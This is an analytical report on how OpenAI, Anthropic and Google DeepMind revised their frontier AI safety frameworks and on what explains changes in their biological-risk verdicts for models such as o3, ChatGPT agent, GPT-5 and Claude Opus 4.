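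The 2025 version's halt at Critical is stricter than the beta's in one way, because it drops two exceptions. The beta let OpenAI resume development once safeguards brought the score back to High, and it let work that made the model safer continue throughout. But under the 2025 version, OpenAI can end the halt by specifying safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and it wrote detailed guidance only for High. Specifying them is not enough, because a separate passage requires that the safeguards also sufficiently minimize the risk during development. The beta also required "dependable evidence" that a Critical model would not start Critical-level tasks unless someone told it to, which the 2025 version does not explicitly require.

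The loosening is clearest in testing. Suppose OpenAI trains a model with eight times the effective compute of the last one it tested. Under the beta, it would have tested three times, at roughly each doubling. Under the 2025 version, it must test the model before release, and it tests an earlier checkpoint only if it expects a severe risk during development. The beta also required tests "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", so it did not rely on compute alone. This matters because OpenAI could argue that compute is now a poor guide, since it says that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training.

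In the beta, OpenAI promised outside audits but let the Safety Advisory Group decide when to hold them, so no particular model was guaranteed one. The 2025 version makes the audits optional. OpenAI's change log covers the end of the drills, but not the changes to the audits or the compute trigger.

### Anthropic: four rounds of changes

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the company's scaling policy. Anthropic had promised to stop training more capable models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. Later revisions of the policy changed when that promise applied and what the safeguards had to achieve.

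| Duty before | Duty after | Change | Anthropic's reason | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run preset tests that go off while a model is still well short of danger | October 2024: make an affirmative case that the model is far enough below the threshold | Unclear | Preset tests can miss new risks or be too cautious | Anthropic's own executives judge the case |
| Test every three months, and after each fourfold rise in effective compute | October 2024: six months instead of three | Looser | Frequent deadlines crowded out better tests | Six months is a long time when AI improves quickly |
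| Make stealing the weights expensive even for states | October 2024: no protection required against states that specifically target Anthropic | Looser | Models at this level would add little to what states can do | Anthropic called the change a clarification |
| Define the next level's capabilities and tests before training a model at the current level | March 2025: reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Looser | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels | Less time to prepare |
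| Guard the weights against most insiders | May 2025: guard them only against insiders without access to the systems that process weights | Looser | Few employees could steal the weights | A single theft could supply everyone |
| Withdraw a model, delete its weights or pause training if ASL-3 safeguards are impossible | February 2026: maintain ASL-3 protections, with no fixed duty to pause over biology | Looser | One company's pause could leave the world less safe | The duty to pause gave the policy its force |
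| Expect to need ASL-4 safeguards for the higher threshold | February 2026: protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Looser | One company may be unable to achieve more alone | The higher threshold no longer brings a higher minimum standard |
| Publish summaries of capability and safeguards reports when releasing a model | February 2026: also publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Tighter | The public should see how capabilities and safeguards fit together | Outside review is seldom mandatory |

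### The sixfold buffer

In its first policy, Anthropic aimed for tests that would trigger well before a model became dangerous. Suppose, in invented units, that a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the tests should trigger at 100. Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase, so a model that just missed triggering them at 99 units would be tested again at 396, still about a third below the danger point. That margin let training continue while staff ran the tests.

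The buffer was much less exact than it sounds because nobody knew where the danger point was. Anthropic acknowledged this when it removed the figure, writing that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support a precise buffer. It replaced the buffer with informal forecasts of how much models would improve. The new duty was probably tighter for a model with ambiguous results, because Anthropic now also had to show that a model was below the threshold. The old duty gave outsiders more to check, though, when a model was clearly improving fast but not yet close to the threshold.

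*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic had replaced specific safeguards with something closer to a promise to make a good argument. It applied the "LeCun test", named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts that AI poses catastrophic risks. A policy passes if it would be sufficient even if the company applying it did not take the danger seriously. The commentary judged that Anthropic's new procedure failed because it ultimately depended on a decision by the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, and it recommended strong outside auditing.

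The commentary also found a gap in the timetable. Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether six months had passed since its last full assessment. If it checked after five and a half months and again after seven and a half, it could keep that promise and still go more than six months without a full assessment. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy meant an assessment at least every six months. The company was unlikely to exploit the gap, but the exchange shows how hard it is to tell exactly what the company had promised.

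In the discussion below the post, a reader relayed a criticism from SaferAI, an organization that assesses AI companies' risk management, that the new policy was weaker and vaguer than the old one. One commenter compared the policies duty by duty and agreed that the new one was vaguer and its safeguards on releasing models were weaker, but didn't think the security standard was weaker. Another participant, who had called the security standard too vague, came to accept it because nobody yet knew which measures would work best, so a fixed list might waste effort. That is a good defense of flexible safeguards, but it also strengthens the case for outside auditors, since somebody has to judge whether they are good enough.

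In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. Its May 2025 policy does not include this promise, and the change log does not mention the removal, though it lists several other changes to Anthropic's "procedural commitments". A company that has not budgeted for a pause will find it harder to carry one out, even if its policy requires one.

### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

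In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise that would have kept its planning one level ahead of its models. This had a limited effect on biology, because the same revision defined the higher threshold, CBRN-4. Anthropic expected that threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards but had not said what those were. It still had to describe them before training or deploying any model that reached the threshold. That deadline leaves less time to build the safeguards, and security measures can take a long time.

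The May change took effect on the 14th, days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Until then, the only insiders the security standard had excluded from the threats it covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic now excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined by access rather than skill as anyone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore does not require protection against the employees best placed to copy the weights.

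Anthropic said that the main danger at CBRN-3 is mass access to an unguarded model, that this is more likely to come from a universal jailbreak than from theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. But even one employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model, and Anthropic could not take it back as it can patch a jailbreak. The argument is stronger if insider theft is very unlikely, but Anthropic did not estimate the likelihood.

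The revision loosened the ASL-3 security standard shortly before Anthropic declared, in May 2025, that it had met it. The company may also have met the old standard, but its claim refers to the narrower version.

### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic could not apply ASL-3 safeguards to a model that needed them, it would first try interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harshest of these steps rarely, if ever.

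Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It still commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections for known weapons, but it has mostly dropped the duty to pause. It must delay in two situations, when it has a clear lead over its competitors and when they all have strong safeguards that it has not matched, and only for models that have crossed, or will soon cross, its threshold for automated AI research. Crossing only a biological threshold would not oblige Anthropic to pause, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

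For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect model weights to roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organization RAND. In its own plan, Anthropic promises protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3 for a wider range of uses, and policy proposals for detecting such threats early. Under the 2025 policy, it had expected to need ASL-4 security, which would protect against theft by states. Anthropic had never defined ASL-4 in detail, so it gave up only an expectation and a deadline for specifying the safeguards.

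Anthropic argued that higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, citing RAND's view that level 5 is "currently not possible". That does not settle the matter for biology, where Anthropic itself recommends level 4. It also argued that if careful developers paused, careless ones would set the pace. This is a serious objection to a long pause, but a less convincing reason to protect the weights less, since a company can improve its security while it continues to train models, even if the work is expensive and slows its researchers.

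Anthropic deserves some credit for loosening its policy openly. It wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 in a way that was easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It must also now describe the overall danger from its models in its Risk Reports, including where its safeguards fall short of its recommendations. But reaching a biological threshold does not trigger outside review, which is required only if a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, asks for it.

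### Google DeepMind: a higher standard that remains a recommendation

In its 2026 revision, Google DeepMind raised the security level it recommends for models at its CBRN critical level from 2 to 2+, on a scale that follows RAND's. Level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government, through measures such as background checks, insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. Google DeepMind strengthened its standard on insiders less than a year after Anthropic narrowed its own.

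This is tighter as written, but the level is a recommendation to the whole field. Google DeepMind may use a lower level if its security matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if it decides the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. It also writes that the recommendations will have limited social value unless every frontier developer follows them.

Google DeepMind's duty on misuse is firmer. The company may release a model that has reached the critical level only after an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. In April 2026 it tightened the duty again by applying a similar review at the lower tracked level, though it gives no figure for "acceptable" risk. The duty covers only external release. The company considers its ordinary controls sufficient against misuse by its own staff.

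The GovAI team member's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, counts the higher security standard as an improvement but describes the new governance section as thin and outside accountability as limited. The criticism is fair, since the section is one paragraph long and Google DeepMind refers to the body that approves releases only as "the appropriate governance function".

### When a rival is less careful

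All three developers have given themselves some room to adjust if another company releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

| Developer and period | What allows an adjustment | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public |
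| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | OpenAI rigorously confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
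| Anthropic, 2026 | High risk across the industry, with Anthropic relying partly on its own small share of that risk | Publish a comparison with competitors and, if the argument plays a major role, get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Other public models have similar capabilities and weaker safeguards | Weigh this in its ordinary risk assessment |

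The case for such clauses is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an attacker can use another, and they make the safeguarded model less useful to legitimate biologists. But each company's contribution to the risk can look negligible while the total grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unguarded rival model raises the yearly chance of a severe attack from 1 percent to 3 percent. A second company then relaxes its safeguards and adds 0.1 percentage points, which seems trivial next to 3 percent. If five companies reason this way, together they add 0.5 percentage points, half of the original 1 percent risk.

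OpenAI's conditions are the most specific, and the requirement to remain more protective than the rival prevents a straightforward race to the bottom. Outside these conditions, however, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models when it makes its ordinary judgment of whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI does not have to announce that a rival's conduct affected the result. Google DeepMind's entire approach has the same weakness.

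*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepted the idea behind Anthropic's 2024 clause but called for a plainer public warning than any developer's clause requires. The commentary argued that a company taking large risks because others are taking larger ones should say so in terms the public would understand, such as the number of deaths it expects to cause per year.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

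California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's code of practice, which companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act, also requires a framework and regular reassessment.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both. The company commits to recording material changes and its reasons in a change log, publishing them within 30 days, and presenting them to a board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance in the EU. It will reassess the framework at least every 12 months. If it finds that it has not followed the framework as the EU code requires, it must draw up and carry out a plan to correct this.

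These rules make it harder to change a framework quietly, but a developer can still loosen one if it publishes its reasons. They may encourage loosening, because a company risks a penalty for breaking a written duty but not for deleting the duty and explaining why.

Developers can also keep their more ambitious promises outside the legal document. OpenAI maintains the Preparedness Framework separately, for practices that may go beyond the law, and Anthropic handles legal requirements in separate compliance documents. OpenAI's legal document does not repeat the promise to halt at its Critical threshold or the conditions for responding to a rival's release. OpenAI could apparently drop either from the Preparedness Framework without having to justify the change under its legal procedure.

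The biological thresholds are better protected against rewording, because OpenAI's legal document repeats the High and Critical definitions. If OpenAI rewrote the definitions in the Preparedness Framework, it would have to either leave conflicting ones in the legal document or change those too and publish its reasons.

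## Finding why a verdict changed: OpenAI's move from Medium to High

OpenAI rated its models Medium for biological threats until early 2025, and in July 2025 it treated one as High for the first time. It had rewritten the High threshold in April, so the new wording is an obvious possible cause. The other possible causes are better models and greater caution.

### Crossing models with wordings

Analysts can separate these causes by judging the older model against the new wording and the newer model against the old wording, using the same standard of proof for both.

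| Older model, new wording | Newer model, old wording | What explains the changed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | Below | The wording |
| Below | Reached | The model |
| Reached | Reached | Either would have been enough |
| Below | Below | Both together, or a change in the decision rule or cut-offs |

Suppose, with invented figures, that the old wording required a model to help 20 more novices in every 100 succeed, and the new wording requires only 10. If the older model helps 12 more succeed and the newer one helps 15, the verdict changed because the wording did, since both models meet the new threshold and miss the old one. If the older model helps 5 more and the newer one helps 25, the verdict changed because the model improved, since the older model misses both thresholds and the newer one meets both.

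When both crossed verdicts are below the threshold, it is also necessary to judge the newer model by the new wording again, this time using the standard of proof that the developer applied to the older model. If the newer model is still below the threshold, the decision rule or the cut-offs must explain the change in verdict, rather than the wording or the model.

The method needs published scores from comparable tests under unchanged conditions, which OpenAI provides only in part.

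### Six verdicts under two versions

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons*, OpenAI rated o1 Medium because the models could help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat, but non-experts could not use them to create one. The other verdicts in the table come from OpenAI's system cards.

| Model | Date | Framework | Verdict | OpenAI on novices |
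|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Late 2024 | Beta | Medium | Non-experts cannot create threats with it |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Beta | Medium | Models cannot yet replace hands-on laboratory skills |
| Deep research | February 25, 2025 | Beta | Medium | Models are "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | Version 2 | Below High | The same warning |
| ChatGPT agent | July 17, 2025 | Version 2 | Treated as High | No "definitive evidence" of meaningful help |
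| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | Version 2 | Treated as High | No "definitive evidence"; the model "remains on the cusp" |

Deep research is a tool that searches the web and writes reports. ChatGPT agent can also operate a browser and run code. The GPT-5 verdict applies to the version that reasons at length before answering.

OpenAI placed o3 below High in April and treated ChatGPT agent as High in July, both under the same wording, so the April revision cannot explain the change by itself. It could still have contributed if ChatGPT agent would not have reached High under the beta wording.

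### The tests the models share

OpenAI reported results for all six models on three tests that have human baselines. The first is a virology test with 350 questions from SecureBio about laboratory experiments that went wrong. The second, ProtocolQA, describes a published procedure with a serious error and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI turned 108 of ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones and had 19 scientists with doctorates take the test for comparison. The third test covers tacit knowledge of laboratory work.

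The table gives the best result OpenAI states for each model. The results for o1 come from OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, and those for deep research come from its *Deep Research System Card* (2025).

| Model | Virology (average human 40%) | ProtocolQA (median expert 42%) | Tacit knowledge (80th-percentile expert 63%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59% | Similar to o3-mini | Between 63% and 68% |
| o3-mini | 53% | 23% | 68% |
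| Deep research | 62% | 28% | 72% |
| o3 | Above 40% | 43%, later revised to below 42% | Above 63%; still the top score in August 2025 |
| ChatGPT agent | Above 40%, but no higher than earlier models | Below 42%, but the top score | Above 63% |
| GPT-5 | Above experts on a harder version | Below ChatGPT agent | Above 63%, but below o3 |

The models also answered long-form questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat. Deep research, o3 and ChatGPT agent all scored above 20 percent at every stage with refusals removed. OpenAI had written in January that this test was nearing saturation, so passing it no longer distinguishes one model from another. Ho and Berg found the same problem with most of the multiple-choice biology tests that developers describe publicly.

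In April, o3 scored 43 percent on ProtocolQA with web access and without refusals, just above the median expert, and OpenAI placed it below High. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, although it scored below the median expert. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) also lowered o3's score, after further work to keep the model from finding answers online, and this put ChatGPT agent ahead of o3. The original lead over the median expert was very small, and one percentage point is only about one question out of 108. If the questions are a random sample of the problems OpenAI could have asked about, a score of 43 percent has a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

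The virology scores can't be compared directly across models, because for GPT-5 OpenAI switched to a harder version of the test in which more than one answer can be correct. The expert baseline on that version is 22.1 percent. OpenAI's models had not become much worse at virology, even though GPT-5 scored 41.4 percent on SecureBio's own virology test and deep research had scored 62 percent.

Refusals complicate the comparison too. On ProtocolQA, o3-mini scored 18 percent before its safety training and 23 percent after it, although removing refusals should raise a model's score. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, an essay on LessWrong, reports that most of the scores for o1-preview, an early release of o1, came from a near-final version that OpenAI was still training.

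Even a careful reader may not be able to tell from the system cards which conditions changed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked system cards against the STREAM reporting standard. The o3 card at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA and 8 of 22 for the long-form questions.

### Deep research before the rewrite, o3 after it

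OpenAI released the deep research card seven weeks before version 2 replaced the beta. It wrote that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, that this "would cross our high risk threshold", and that it expected models to get there "in the near future". So OpenAI was already predicting a High verdict, based on help to novices, before it changed the wording.

OpenAI's prediction that a steady trend would take its models past the threshold also suggests that it was comparing each model with textbooks and search engines, although the beta didn't state a baseline. The prediction makes much less sense if OpenAI was comparing each model with the chatbots already on the market, because small gains over a rising baseline would never accumulate. The 2021 baseline in version 2 may have mostly put OpenAI's existing practice in writing.

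The February warning was correct under the beta as well as version 2, because the beta's High threshold included help to people with one introductory biology course. But its phrase "novices create known biological threats" is closer to version 2 than to the beta, which referred to people with basic training and did not require the threat to be known. OpenAI may already have been working from a draft of version 2, in which case the warning was not independent of the revision.

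What changed between January and February is less clear. In January, OpenAI said its models could not enable non-experts because making a biological threat takes hands-on laboratory skills. Less than four weeks later, it said they were almost able to help novices. The best score had risen by 5 points on ProtocolQA and by 3 on virology, where o1 had held the record. None of the published tests measured hands-on skill, and OpenAI did not say whether a model could now make up for the lack of it. Experts who tried deep research thought the average novice "would not be fully enabled" by it.

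OpenAI dated version 2 April 15, 2025, and released o3 and its card the next day. In the card, OpenAI (2025) reported that its Safety Advisory Group had found o3 to be below High under the new wording. Deep research, which was judged by the old wording, ran on an early version of o3, so this is close to judging one model by both wordings, and the verdict was in effect the same. If the finished o3 was more capable, as its ProtocolQA score suggests, then even a stronger model did not reach High under the new wording.

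OpenAI also repeated the February warning almost word for word in the o3 card, including the statement that meaningful help to novices would cross the High threshold. It evidently thought the threshold had stayed in about the same place. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI presumably knew o3's results when it finished version 2 and could have chosen the wording with them in mind.

The new wording probably would not have changed o1's verdict either. The change that most favored a High verdict was the 2021 baseline, but both versions require that people be able to create a threat with the model. OpenAI believed at the time that novices would still fail because they lacked laboratory skills. If so, the model had not enabled them, whatever the baseline.

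### ChatGPT agent by the old wording

Under the beta, a model could reach High by helping people who had basic training or by enabling experts to develop a novel threat, even a weak one.

The evidence on how much ChatGPT agent could help novices was mixed. OpenAI summarized the views of seven experts who each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They saw substantial potential for uplift, particularly for graduate students and for researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought an inexperienced user, such as an undergraduate with some knowledge of biology, would still need practical skills and critical judgment. The model also made mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. The experts worried most about a resourceful novice who persisted.

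An undergraduate with some biology almost exactly matches the beta's example of a person with basic training, and fits version 2's "novice" equally well. Both wordings therefore lead to the same uncertain answer, unless the beta's baseline included the latest chatbots. In that case ChatGPT agent would have been further from High under the beta, because it was only a small improvement on o3.

The revision changed what OpenAI published about how much its models help experts. For deep research, OpenAI reported that none of 31 scenarios for designing a novel threat reached "high" or "critical". For ChatGPT agent, it reported only that no trial was rated "Critical", the only level for which version 2 still has an expert test. It also said the model gave no significant uplift in designing threats that were novel, feasible and dangerous. This finding makes it less likely that the model would have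 been rated High under the beta's expert test, but doesn't rule it out, because that test also counted weak threats.

The label also changed meaning. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) noted that ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI had classified as High, but the beta's release rule had barred the release of any product that scored High after safeguards. This makes the change of label look bigger than the change in OpenAI's assessment. It does not affect the comparison with deep research, which OpenAI rated below High even before safeguards.

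The next table shows the verdict for each model under each wording, assuming a model is rated High only when the evidence shows that it is.

| Model | Beta wording | Version 2 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research | Below High (OpenAI's verdict) | Below High, judging by o3 |
| o3 | Below High, judging by deep research | Below High (OpenAI's verdict) |
| ChatGPT agent | Not shown to be High for novices; uncertain for experts | Not shown to be High, though OpenAI treated it as High |
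| GPT-5 | Not shown to be High for novices | Not shown to be High, though OpenAI treated it as High |

By that standard, neither the wording nor the model clearly takes any of the four over the threshold. This suggests that the verdict changed because of the decision rule or the cut-offs.

### The evidence OpenAI lacked

OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent "could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", which it called its defined threshold for High. The threshold in its framework is slightly different, requiring only that novices can create a known threat and not mentioning severe harm. Evidence that novices could produce a small amount of a known biological agent might meet the framework's threshold without being evidence of severe harm.

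The tests OpenAI describes in the card were also unlikely to produce definitive evidence. In each test, either the model worked alone or experts questioned it, and no novices took part. The closest thing to a direct test, the randomized laboratory trial with novices, came only in February 2026 and did not settle the question.

Without definitive evidence, OpenAI argued that recent gains could together take a model across the High threshold, even if each might look minor in isolation. Its previous models had already been on the cusp of High, and ChatGPT agent was an incremental improvement on them. This argument depends on a fixed baseline, so version 2 supports it better than the beta did. But OpenAI had relied on much the same reasoning in February, when it predicted that the trend would continue.

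Version 2 of the framework allows OpenAI to treat a model as High as a precaution, but does not require it. After the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results, it can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. OpenAI does not list treating a model as though it had crossed, although the list is not exhaustive. OpenAI does promise to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even before a formal decision, and to allow for the uncertainty in test results. Neither promise obliges it to apply the full High safeguards to a model in doubt.

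Version 2 also does not require definitive evidence to classify a model as High. The decision rests on "holistic judgment", so the Safety Advisory Group could have concluded from the same results that ChatGPT agent had probably crossed the threshold. OpenAI instead made a weaker claim and adopted the same safeguards. The framework left that choice open, so OpenAI could treat two similar models differently without breaking its rules.

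OpenAI's reason changed again three weeks later. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it was treating GPT-5 as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for updates that might make the model more capable. The card does not repeat the argument about accumulating gains. By then a High verdict also took less work, since version 2 allows OpenAI to reuse safeguards from one release to the next.

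### New wording, better models or more caution

OpenAI's April revision of the threshold seems unlikely to have changed its view of what ChatGPT agent could do. The main evidence that the wording mattered is timing, since OpenAI gave its first High verdict in July. But OpenAI still rated o3 below High after the revision, and it had predicted in February that its models would soon reach High under the old text. The new baseline may have made the July verdict easier to defend, and the new approach to safeguards explains why OpenAI could release a product rated High.

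Better models are a more plausible cause, and most press coverage gave this explanation. Fortune said the High classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, which is more than OpenAI had claimed. Models did improve over the whole period. The best score on ProtocolQA rose from about 23 percent in January to between 28 and 42 percent in July, even after OpenAI's correction.

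The progress from o3 to ChatGPT agent is harder to find. The agent scored no higher than o3 on virology, and o3 still had the highest score on tacit knowledge. SecureBio found that the agent performed at roughly o3's level, except on tasks that require finding and combining many sources. Of ten very hard questions of that kind, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. This probably overstates the general improvement, because SecureBio chose questions that o3 usually got wrong and that depended on searching the literature. The agent did worse than o3 on two other SecureBio tests, but those results are weak evidence of its ability, because the product had apparently changed during testing and begun to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning.

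Still, SecureBio thought the agent's ability to combine sources gave it some new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious user. The agent could also handle requests with several parts, covering background, experimental design and practical help, in one conversation. These are reasons to rate it above o3 that the shared tests would not capture, but they don't show that a novice could finish the work.

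GPT-5 provides a cleaner comparison, because SecureBio ran the same five tests ten times each on GPT-5 and on o3.

| SecureBio test | o3 (below High) | GPT-5 (treated as High) |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 42.0% | 41.4% |
| Virology, text only | 44.8% | 46.0% |
| Human pathogens | 58.3% | 53.7% |
| Molecular biology | 49.2% | 48.0% |
| World-class biology | 44.1% | 47.6% |
| Average | 47.7% | 47.3% |

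In manual testing, SecureBio also found the versions of GPT-5 and o3 without refusals broadly similar. On a long task about designing DNA for virology research, these versions scored 0.825 (GPT-5) and 0.830 (o3).

For GPT-5, OpenAI also introduced TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions that scientists wrote from their own unpublished laboratory procedures. OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4 percent, as an indicative threshold, which it has rarely published for biology. GPT-5 beat o3 by one percentage point. Unless the threshold falls within that gap, both models are on the same side of it, so it cannot explain why OpenAI gave them different verdicts.

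The remaining explanation is that OpenAI became more cautious about borderline models, which is also the explanation it gave. In April it described its models as on the cusp of helping novices and placed o3 below High. In August it described GPT-5 as still on the cusp but treated it as High.

An invented example shows why a small gain in capability is not enough to explain the changed verdict. Suppose OpenAI thought there was a 40 percent chance that o3 was above the threshold and a 50 percent chance that ChatGPT agent was. Neither model would be rated High if OpenAI required 80 percent confidence, and both would be if it required only more than 20 percent. The two models would get different verdicts only if the required level fell between 40 and 50 percent. That is possible, but a change in the required level is the simpler explanation.

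*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers. Precaution makes sense here because OpenAI had no test that could determine whether the model met the High threshold.

But the same argument applied to o3. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, agrees that ChatGPT agent might provide meaningful uplift but argues that OpenAI had not ruled this out for earlier models either. It notes that o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and that OpenAI never explained why such a model would not meaningfully help a novice. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes the same complaint about other developers,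 which publish strong scores without explaining why those scores indicate safety.

o3's scores did not prove that it was High, because a model can answer questions better than a virologist without being able to teach a beginner to do a virologist's work. But a precautionary verdict does not require proof, and OpenAI has not explained why it applied that standard in July and not in April. One possible reason is that its safeguards were not ready earlier. In February and April it wrote that it was stepping up investment in them, and a High verdict on o3 would have required it to have them in place before release. OpenAI has not said that this influenced the verdict, and the published scores cannot show whether it did.

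OpenAI was still using this cautious wording in the card for a later model, *GPT-5.5 Instant*, where it again wrote that it was "treating" the model as High.

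## Finding why a verdict changed: Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic changed its verdict without first rewording the threshold. In February 2025 it placed Claude Sonnet 3.7 below the CBRN-3 threshold. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. Anthropic revised its policy twice in between, but kept the threshold's wording and the rule for doubtful cases. The change must therefore have come from a more capable model, from different tests or cut-offs, or from applying the same rule more strictly.

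### Sonnet 4 as a comparison

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 and placed Sonnet 4 below CBRN-3. The company judged both models by the same wording, rule, tests and cut-offs, so none of these can be the reason their verdicts differ.

Anthropic would almost certainly have cleared Sonnet 3.7 again in May, because it cleared Sonnet 4, which did slightly better in the planning trial. Under the trial's updated rubric, Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift ratio of 1.53, Sonnet 4 had 1.70 and Opus 4 had 2.53.

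Opus 4 would have been at least as hard to clear in February. The rubric was more lenient then, so the model's ratio would probably have been higher. The long virology tasks already had an 80 percent mark for ruling the threshold in, and Opus 4 passed that mark on one of the two tasks.

| Model | Tests and cut-offs of February 2025 | Tests and cut-offs of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Below (Anthropic's verdict) | Below, judging by Sonnet 4 |
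| Claude Opus 4 | Probably not ruled out | Not ruled out (Anthropic's verdict) |

The gap between the two May models is unlikely to be due to chance, although each group had only nine people. Participants averaged 63 percent with Opus 4 and 42 percent with Sonnet 4, a difference of 21 points. The 95 percent range for that difference excludes zero whether Anthropic's ± figures are standard deviations (about 10 to 32 points) or 95 percent margins (about 4 to 38 points).

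The trial may exaggerate the gap because participants used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released model. The company planned more testing but did not expect it to change the verdict.

Most of the jump that led to the new verdict came from releasing a model in Opus, Anthropic's more capable line. Sonnet 3.7 had no Opus counterpart. From one Sonnet to the next, the ratio rose only from 1.53 to 1.70, and the verdict stayed the same.

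### Where Opus 4 did better

Opus 4 did not improve on every test. It did no better than Sonnet 3.7 on the questions about biological weapons. In another test, models had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and get past DNA suppliers' screening. Every model could do one or the other, but none could do both.

The clear gains were in the planning trial, the long virology tasks and interviews by experts. Anthropic attributed the improvement on the long tasks mainly to better design of genetic sequences, which is done on a computer. A graduate whose main difficulty is growing an agent in a laboratory would benefit much less from that gain than the total score suggests.

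The experts' opinions also changed. For Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic reported that some experts thought the model made too many critical mistakes for a whole attack to succeed, while others noticed marked improvement in some areas. For Opus 4, several outside partners told Anthropic that the model "performed qualitatively differently" from any they had tested. These judgments carry some weight because they came from people outside Anthropic, but there was no fixed cut-off to compare them with.

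Outsiders cannot reconstruct the whole decision from the published scores. Anthropic tested several snapshots of each model during training and gave its decision-makers a report of every snapshot's scores, while the card mostly reports the final model's scores. Considering all the snapshots is cautious, but it means the evidence behind the verdict may have been more worrying than the evidence in the card.

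A change in cut-offs is a poor explanation for Anthropic's different verdicts. Anthropic kept the acceptable limit for the planning trial at a ratio of 2.8. Sonnet 3.7's original ratio of 2.1 was 25 percent below that limit, and Opus 4's was about 10 percent below. If Anthropic had always wanted a margin of, say, 15 percent, it would have cleared the first model and not the second. It has not published a margin, but an unchanged standard could have produced both verdicts. For OpenAI's o3 and ChatGPT agent, a single standard could explain both verdicts only if it happened to fall in the very small gap between the two models.

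### What the decision rule did

The next table applies Anthropic's rule for doubtful cases, in force since October 2024, and the opposite rule to the three models.

| Model | Reached unless shown to be below (Anthropic's rule) | Below unless shown to have reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Below | Below |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Below | Below |
| Claude Opus 4 | Treated as reached | Below |

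The rule covered all three models, so it cannot be what changed between February and May. But the result required both the rule and the stronger model. Under the opposite rule, Opus 4 would have counted as below the threshold, because Anthropic had not determined that it was above.

Anthropic had warned in a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy that there may be "a substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk. Such a verdict reflects the limits of the tests as much as the model's abilities, so better tests could reverse it even if the model stayed the same.

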